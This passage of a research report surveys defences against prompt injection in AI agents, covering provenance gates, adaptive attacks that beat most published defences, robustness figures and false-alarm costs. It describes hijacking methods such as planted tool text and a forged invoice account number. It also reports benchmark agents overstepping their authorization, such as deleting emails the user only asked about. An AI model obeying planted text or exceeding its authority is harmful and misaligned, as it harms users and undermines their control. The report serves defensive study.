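In a separate stress test of the software that reads web pages, however, 428 of 600 attacks on the pages' structure and metadata succeeded. The lists of required facts are also hard to write. When GPT-5.4 wrote them for 12 new tools, it exactly matched only 46% of the facts that experts considered necessary, or 88% under looser matching. Reaching 100% took further testing and an expert's approval.

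The paper also compares ECA with a language model that judges each action as a whole, much as a magistrate would under *Gates*. GPT-5.4 approved 99% of unsafe actions in this role, and the best of four improved versions still approved 79%. These figures may be misleading, because the basic judge approved a smaller share of legitimate actions (85%) than of unsafe ones, so it probably lacked the information it needed. ECA scored perfectly on a larger set of recorded decisions, but only on the assumption that every certificate was correct.

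### One attacker behind several sources

Multiplying error rates makes sense for accidental errors, but attackers cause errors deliberately. In the tests of ECA's verifiers, each group of attacks fooled its target either every time or never. An attacker who has found two methods that always work can use both at once, and multiplying their success rates gives 1 × 1 = 1. When Zhang and colleagues tried this against two unrepaired verifiers, all 100 attacks got through. Three combined attacks on repaired verifiers failed in all 300 attempts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that security depends on strengthening each channel, not on independence alone.

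A simple calculation shows how quickly a shared attacker cancels the benefit of extra checks. Let $c$ be the chance that one attacker controls every channel and can fool them all. Otherwise, suppose that each of $m$ verifiers makes independent errors at rate $\epsilon$. The chance that they all accept a false claim is

$$c + (1-c)\,\epsilon^m$$

With $\epsilon$ at 5% and $c$ at 1% (both invented), two verifiers fail together about 1.2% of the time and three about 1.0%. A hundred verifiers would still fail together 1% of the time, because adding verifiers does not reduce $c$.

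For the invoice, $c$ is close to 1 whenever the attacker wrote the document, because the code verifier and the screenshot verifier would both correctly report the attacker's account number printed on it. The verifiers read the invoice independently, but it is their only source, so their agreement is not evidence that its author is honest.

Zhang and colleagues concede most of this. Their bound doesn't apply if an attacker jointly controls the page's code, appearance, accessibility tree and record of origin, and they don't claim to have shown that the system is robust in that case. The system ultimately relies on the user's instruction, on origin information from the browser or operating system, and on lists of approved parties kept outside the page. A vendor register would be such a list.

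### ToolFence checks each argument's source

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, let untrusted data into an action if it comes from the source the user's request implies. Before the agent starts, a separate model reads only the request and the tool descriptions that the developer has approved. It writes out the permitted calls, and gives each argument one of three rules:

- The value must match one in the user's request or in a trusted record fixed before the task began.
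- The value must come from a particular field in the output of a particular tool, used in the current session.
- The agent may choose the value, because it isn't sensitive.

Ordinary code checks every proposed call against these rules, the stage of the task and the number of uses left. For the invoice, the account number would have to come from the supplier's email, and the permission would cover one payment. The code would therefore block a second payment, or a payment to an account number taken from a different email. As with AuthGraph, it would still allow a payment if the account number had been changed on the invoice itself.

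If the first model fails to foresee a legitimate step, ToolFence sends the proposed call to another model, which can grant a new permission for those exact values. Tool results can never create a permission by themselves.

With Qwen3-max as the agent's model, ToolFence reduced attack success on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the attacker does | No defence | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Plants text in tool results | 21.2% | 0% |
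| ASB | Plants text in tool results or memory | 40.2% | 4.2% |
| MCPTox | Plants text in tool descriptions | 38.1% | 6.1% |
| AgentLAB | Spreads an attack over a long task | 76.3% | 29.4% |

With ToolFence, the agent completed 64.3% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with 66.3% without it. When Li and colleagues removed the argument rules in a test with Llama 3.3 70B, attack success on ASB rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the option to grant new permissions hardly affected security but cut task completion under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%.

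In the AgentLAB result, one attacker controls several records and spreads the instructions across them so that the harmful action looks like a necessary step in the task. The reviewing model may then grant an overly broad permission. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ToolFence has difficulty with attacks closely tied to the logic of the task.

Checking where a value came from can also fail when the user's own request contains the attacker's value. In a test of 285 unauthorized calls, ToolFence wrongly allowed five, all from one task in which the request gave the attacker's account number as the new landlord's. The check passed because the number came from the user's request, the most trusted source available. Li and colleagues call this an intrinsic limitation of checking where values come from. It could easily happen in practice, because someone fooled by a fraudulent letter may type the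 number into the request themselves.

### Agents that overstep without an attacker

An agent may do more than the user allowed even if it has read nothing hostile. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks which emails she could archive or delete. The agent lists them, but also archives and deletes some. It picks only unimportant emails, so it would pass a test for harm.

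The AuthorizationBench benchmark has 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases of agents overstepping. Each task specifies what the user asked for and which actions would go beyond it. The agent is able to take those actions, so the benchmark tests whether it refrains from them, not whether access controls block them. The researchers ran every task with four recent models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three kinds of agent software.

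Agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one GPT-5.6 Sol setup to 26.6% for one GLM 5.3 setup. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort). The researchers built the tasks around situations in which agents were known to overstep, so the paper goes too far in suggesting that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one. But they counted only the violations they had specified in advance, so they may have missed others.

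In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious text (17.6%). Some of the ordinary pressures came from the user's instructions or settings. A gate that checks only for the influence of untrusted text would detect nothing in those cases.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after adjusting for the model, the software, the reasoning effort and the type of task. Agents that ask may be more careful in other ways, though, so asking may not have caused the difference. The "user" was a language model that followed a near-fixed script and refused any proposal outside the authorization. Real users may be tired, in a hurry, or unsure what they meant to allow.

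### Asking a person

When no trusted source can confirm a fact, the usual fallback is to ask the user. ECA does this in some cases where the evidence is incomplete, and the ECA paper says that people should still confirm financial transfers, deletions and other high-impact actions. Li and colleagues are more doubtful, arguing that frequent requests lead to approval fatigue. They and the Flowsh paper both cite the high approval rates that Anthropic reported.

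A careful reviewer can still have a high approval rate. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of requests. Judging reviewers' accuracy requires measuring how often they approve harmful requests and refuse legitimate ones, which neither ToolFence's tests nor AuthorizationBench did. In the *Hearsay* study, human panels missed most of the altered agent records. This is only indirect evidence, because checking a long record for changes is a different task from approving one payment.

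A person can also judge only what the approval prompt contains, and an agent that has mistaken a stranger for someone trusted may repeat the mistake in the prompt. In *Gates*, the Court warned that a magistrate's decision must not be a "mere ratification of the bare conclusions of others". A user who approves a prompt that says only "Pay the supplier's invoice for $840?" is ratifying the agent's conclusions in the same way. The user could judge the payment much better if the prompt stated that the account number came from this morning's email and differs from the one in the vendor register.

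## How well do these gates hold, and what do they cost?

Defences that rely on a model to recognize or resist hostile text have mostly failed when researchers designed attacks specifically against them. Checks outside the model should be harder to beat, but there is little independent evidence on this. In one small study, such a check withstood an attack designed specifically to beat it, but the agent completed about 40% fewer tasks with the check in place. The best late-2026 models resist most planted commands even without such a check, though an attacker who can try hundreds of times still succeeds in many situations.

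### Why a low score on known attacks can mislead

Most published attack success rates are averages over a fixed set of planted texts. Let $s(a)$ be the chance that text $a$ defeats a defence. A benchmark with $n$ texts reports

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(a_i)$$

but an attacker who can keep searching is looking for the single best text, with a success rate of $\max_a s(a)$. If 99 of 100 known texts always fail and the other always works, the benchmark reports 1%, and anyone who finds the working text succeeds every time.

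The most effective attack text may not be in the benchmark. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that developers often use known attacks to build a defence, for instance as training examples, and then hope that it will also stop unfamiliar ones. In most of machine learning, doing well on familiar cases is still partly useful, but an attacker has no reason to stick to them. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break.

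Better testing can expose a broken defence, but it can't prove that a defence works. The noninterference proofs for information-flow systems offer a stronger guarantee because they cover every text an attacker could write, provided the software matches the proof.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences. Ten address prompt injection, and two address jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model misbehave. The automated attackers had a large computing budget. They proposed texts and used the score each one received to write better ones. The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. Attack success exceeded 90% for most of the twelve defences.

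Telling the model what to disregard worked very badly against adaptive attacks. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both spotlighting, which marks text by its source, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against the same defenses.

Training models to resist injection did no better. MetaSecAlign, a successor to SecAlign, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the adaptive attack raised it to 96%. StruQ failed in every case, although in that test the attacker only had to make the model produce a specific phrase.

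The researchers also tested four classifiers that screen text for injections. Attacks beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office messages, so a classifier strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate text. Combining several classifiers didn't stop the attacks either.

MELON, which reruns the model without the user's request, was the only causal test in the study. With Llama 3.3 70B, an automated attacker that knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one that knew how it worked succeeded 95%. The attackers found texts that produced the harmful call only in the original run. AttriGuard's developers had similar success against MELON on another model, so the weakness probably isn't specific to one test.

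These percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the benchmarks and the attackers' goals differ. They show that a defence can be beaten, but they don't measure how much work a real attacker would need. For example, the automated attacker could see how confident each classifier was that a text was malicious, which a stranger sending an email usually can't. But the people in the competition beat every defence they faced, even with limited information and feedback. In a selected subset of cases, they collectively succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

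None of the twelve is an information-flow system. Five of the study's fourteen authors also helped create CaMeL, but they didn't include it.

### One adaptive test outside the model

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tried to fill part of that gap in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. They work at LaunchSafe, which builds agent security tools of this kind. They compare seven designs that enforce rules outside the model, including CaMeL, FIDES and RTBAS, and warn that the evidence for them comes almost entirely from fixed attacks. Their abstract overstates this by saying that every design has faced only fixed attacks. Elsewhere they acknowledge that Progent's developers ran adaptive attacks on it.

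Progent is also the only system they tested. It allows or blocks each tool call using rules about tools and argument values. Ordinary code enforces the rules, but a language model writes them and can loosen them after seeing tool results. Those results can contain planted text, so the researchers designed their adaptive attack to mislead the rule-writing model.

They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, both to act as the agent and to write the rules. They took the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments, paired them with every injection task, and ran the whole test three times.

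| Environment | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent, standard attack | Attack success, Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under standard attack, without and with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9%, 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5%, 20.8% |
| Office workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3%, 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2%, 27.1% |

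On average, the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that disguising the harmful action as routine to fool the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to carry it out, so the low success rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. The office tasks don't measure security, because the small model did not act on the planted text even without Progent. Excluding those tasks, Progent reduces average attack success from about 39% to 6% under the standard attack and 4% under the adaptive one.

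One hand-written attack is also a much weaker test than the automated searches in the study of twelve defences. Narisetty and colleagues didn't try attacks that use only permitted actions, but they name that as the next experiment. An invoice with a swapped account number could be such an attack if the rules let the agent pay whatever account the invoice gives.

There is still good reason to expect a fixed rule to hold up better than a classifier, because an attacker can beat a classifier with any wording it misjudges. If a rule requires the payee to come from the vendor register, better wording doesn't help. The attacker has to change the register, get a false label attached to the account number, or do harm with a payment the rule allows. But Progent doesn't track where values came from, so this test isn't direct evidence about provenance gates. The closest independent evidence is Choi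 and colleagues' data injection test of CaMeL, where protection depended on strict label tracking.

### Where the newest models stand

A gate would be less useful if models rarely followed planted commands. The most detailed recent figures on how often they do come from the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. These figures describe the previous version, since Anthropic has released an upgrade, announced on November 9 in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

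One of the tests uses 1,804 attacks that the security firm Gray Swan selected from public competitions because they worked on several models. They cover 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. An attacker's chance of success against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, it was 9.2% against the best model from another developer and between 24% and 53% against most of the others. The Claude models ran without safeguards specific to prompt injection, but Anthropic's general safety classifiers were on and passed 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. That model was about equally resistant, so the switch probably didn't affect the score much.

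Gray Swan's test uses a fixed set of attacks, and changing the set can change a model's score. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Claude Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 2.0% on it after fifteen attempts. The September system card gives a rate of 4.8% for the same model. Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks in the meantime, which probably explains much of the increase.

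Anthropic also reports a harder test on coding tasks. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios using earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer models. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded with and without probes, which inspect tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. All four models used extended reasoning.

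| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios beaten at least once, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios beaten at least once, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

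For an attacker who can keep trying, the share of scenarios beaten matters more than the share of attempts that succeed. With probes on, about 2% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, but attackers beat 45% of the scenarios within 200 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent 2.05% chance of success, 200 attempts would beat about 98% of the scenarios. Successes therefore cluster in scenarios where the model is weak, while other scenarios withstand all 200 attempts. Repeated attempts are less dangerous than that calculation suggests, but the average success rate can be low even when the agent is easy to hijack in some scenarios.

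Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the system and repeated attempts make detection more likely. The risk of detection is a fair reason, but attackers' lack of knowledge is a weaker one for a widely sold coding agent, since an attacker can buy a copy and practise on it.

Results for one kind of task don't carry over well to another. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but that the trained attacker beat the same model in 11 of 40 coding scenarios with probes on. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted attacks better in coding. VentureBeat reported that it withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test in February 2026, but that when it operated a computer through its screen, the chance of a breach reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards.

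On October 7, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The failure rate for indirect attacks, about 2.9%, is hundreds of times as high as for direct ones. OpenAI and Anthropic used different tests, so the 2.9% can't be compared with Fable 5.1's 0.1%.

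*FrontierBreach*, by the security vendor PromptArmor, compares 22 models from many developers on one benchmark. PromptArmor planted attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and tested the models with five attempts and medium reasoning effort. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest attack success rate at 2.4%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 4.3%, GPT-6 Astra at 7.6% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 10.0%. The rate for xAI's Grok 4.5 was 91.4%. The margins of error for the leading models are 2 to 4 percentage points, so most of the differences between neighbours in this ranking could be chance.

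Opus 5, which appears in both comparisons, had a rate of 10.0% with PromptArmor's five attempts but only 3.6% with ten attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. A buyer who saw only one of these numbers could easily misjudge the model's safety.

Anthropic's tests count only how often a model follows a planted instruction, so much of the argument for a provenance gate still applies even when models score better.

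### Lost tasks, extra computing and labour

Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on AgentPI, their benchmark of tasks in which the agent has to take direction from what it reads. None protected the agent reliably while keeping it useful and fast. Defences that checked actions could enforce firm limits, but some made the agent cost up to three times as much to run as an undefended one, and others refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks. Defences that only screened or marked text cost little to run but missed sophisticated attacks.

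The number of lost tasks depends heavily on the type of task. In the Progent test, the agent completed as many banking tasks with the defence as without it, but fewer than half as many Slack tasks. Some of the loss may be due to the small model that wrote the rules, since Progent's developers had used GPT-4o for that job.

Estimates for CaMeL vary even more. Narisetty and colleagues cite its developers' finding that, with OpenAI's o3, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Garby and colleagues found a far larger drop when they turned on CaMeL's policies in banking tasks. The models, tasks and conditions differ, so these results can't be combined into a single estimate of how much CaMeL reduces task completion.

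Most gates also need extra computing. With Progent, the agent made about 15 times as many model calls per task, mainly because a model wrote the rules and then reconsidered them as the agent worked. If a task normally takes six calls of two seconds each, one after another, 15 times as many would take three minutes instead of 12 seconds. CaMeL's developers report about 2.8 times as much text going into the model and 2.7 times as much coming out. These figures aren't directly comparable with Progent's, because calls vary in length.

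The gates that are easiest to add to an existing agent are badly placed to track provenance. Developers have to rewrite an agent to use CaMeL and adopt a new planner to use FIDES. Progent can sit between an existing agent and its tools, as can FORGE, which checks actions against logical rules. But software in that position has access only to the tool calls and their results, so it can't trace how the model turned an untrusted email into the value of an argument.

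Somebody also has to write the policies and label the data sources. Progent uses a model for much of the policy writing, which saves labour but accounts for many of its extra calls. Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the systems they surveyed adequately specifies how to assign the original labels. They report that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. Treating it as untrusted would be safer, but each forgotten label would then block legitimate work until somebody noticed.

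### When most blocked actions are legitimate

A benchmark can make false alarms look less important than they are, because attacks are far more common in it than in ordinary use. Every case in AgentDojo's attack tests contains an injection, while a real payment agent might handle thousands of legitimate invoices for each malicious one.

As an invented example, suppose a company's agents propose 100,000 payments a year, and attackers cause 100 of them. If a gate blocks 95% of the malicious payments and 2% of the 99,900 legitimate ones, it stops 95 attacks but also blocks 1,998 legitimate payments. About 95% of the payments it blocks are therefore legitimate.

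In general, if $b$ is the share of proposed actions that are attacks, $d$ the share of attacks the gate blocks, and $f$ the share of legitimate actions it blocks, then

$$P(\text{legitimate} \mid \text{blocked}) = \frac{f(1-b)}{f(1-b) + d\,b}$$

The result depends mostly on how common attacks are:

| Share of payments that are attacks | Attacks blocked | Legitimate payments blocked | Share of blocked payments that are legitimate |
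|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,500 | 1,800 | 16% |
| 1% | 950 | 1,980 | 68% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,998 | 95% |
| 0.01% | 9 or 10 | 2,000 | 99.5% |

Catching more attacks barely changes this. Even if the gate blocked all 100 attacks, about 95% of the blocked payments would still be legitimate. For attacks to make up half of the blocked payments, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%. That would be hard to achieve. MELON's false-alarm rate on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, for example, was more than four times the 2% assumed here.

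### Which mistake is worse?

A gate that blocks 21 legitimate payments for every attack can still be worth using, because letting an attack through can do much more harm than blocking a legitimate payment. Courts also have to weigh two kinds of mistake, though none of these evaluations includes that comparison. The usual standard of proof in civil cases assumes that a wrong decision against either side is about equally bad. Criminal cases require stronger proof because convicting an innocent person is considered worse than acquitting a guilty one. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

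A simple formula connects these preferences to a probability. Let $C$ be the cost of acting against someone innocent, or blocking a legitimate payment, and $L$ the cost of letting a guilty person or a malicious payment go. Acting is worthwhile on average when the probability of guilt, or of an attack, exceeds

$$\frac{C}{C+L}$$

If both kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Under Blackstone's ratio, which treats convicting an innocent person as ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, it is 10/11, or about 91%. For a payment agent, wrongly allowing a payment is usually worse than wrongly refusing one, so the threshold is below 50%. If wrongly refusing an $840 payment costs the company $50 in late fees and annoyance, and a malicious payment loses the full $840, the agent should refuse when the probability that the payment is malicious exceeds 50/890, or about 5.6%.

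In the example with 0.1% attacks, a flagged payment has about a 4.5% chance of being malicious, slightly below the threshold, so refusing every flagged payment would cost more than it saves. But a gate can also hold a payment for review, much as police can stop someone briefly on less evidence than an arrest requires. If a review costs $5 and the reviewer always decides correctly, holding a flagged payment is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 5/840, or about 0.6%. The company would spend about $10,500 a year on reviews and prevent about $80,000 in losses.

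If attacks were ten times rarer, the reviews would cost about $10,000 and prevent only about $8,000 in losses. The calculation also assumes an attentive reviewer, which is optimistic when about 21 of every 22 held payments are legitimate. A reviewer who began approving everything out of habit would cost the company just as much and prevent no losses.
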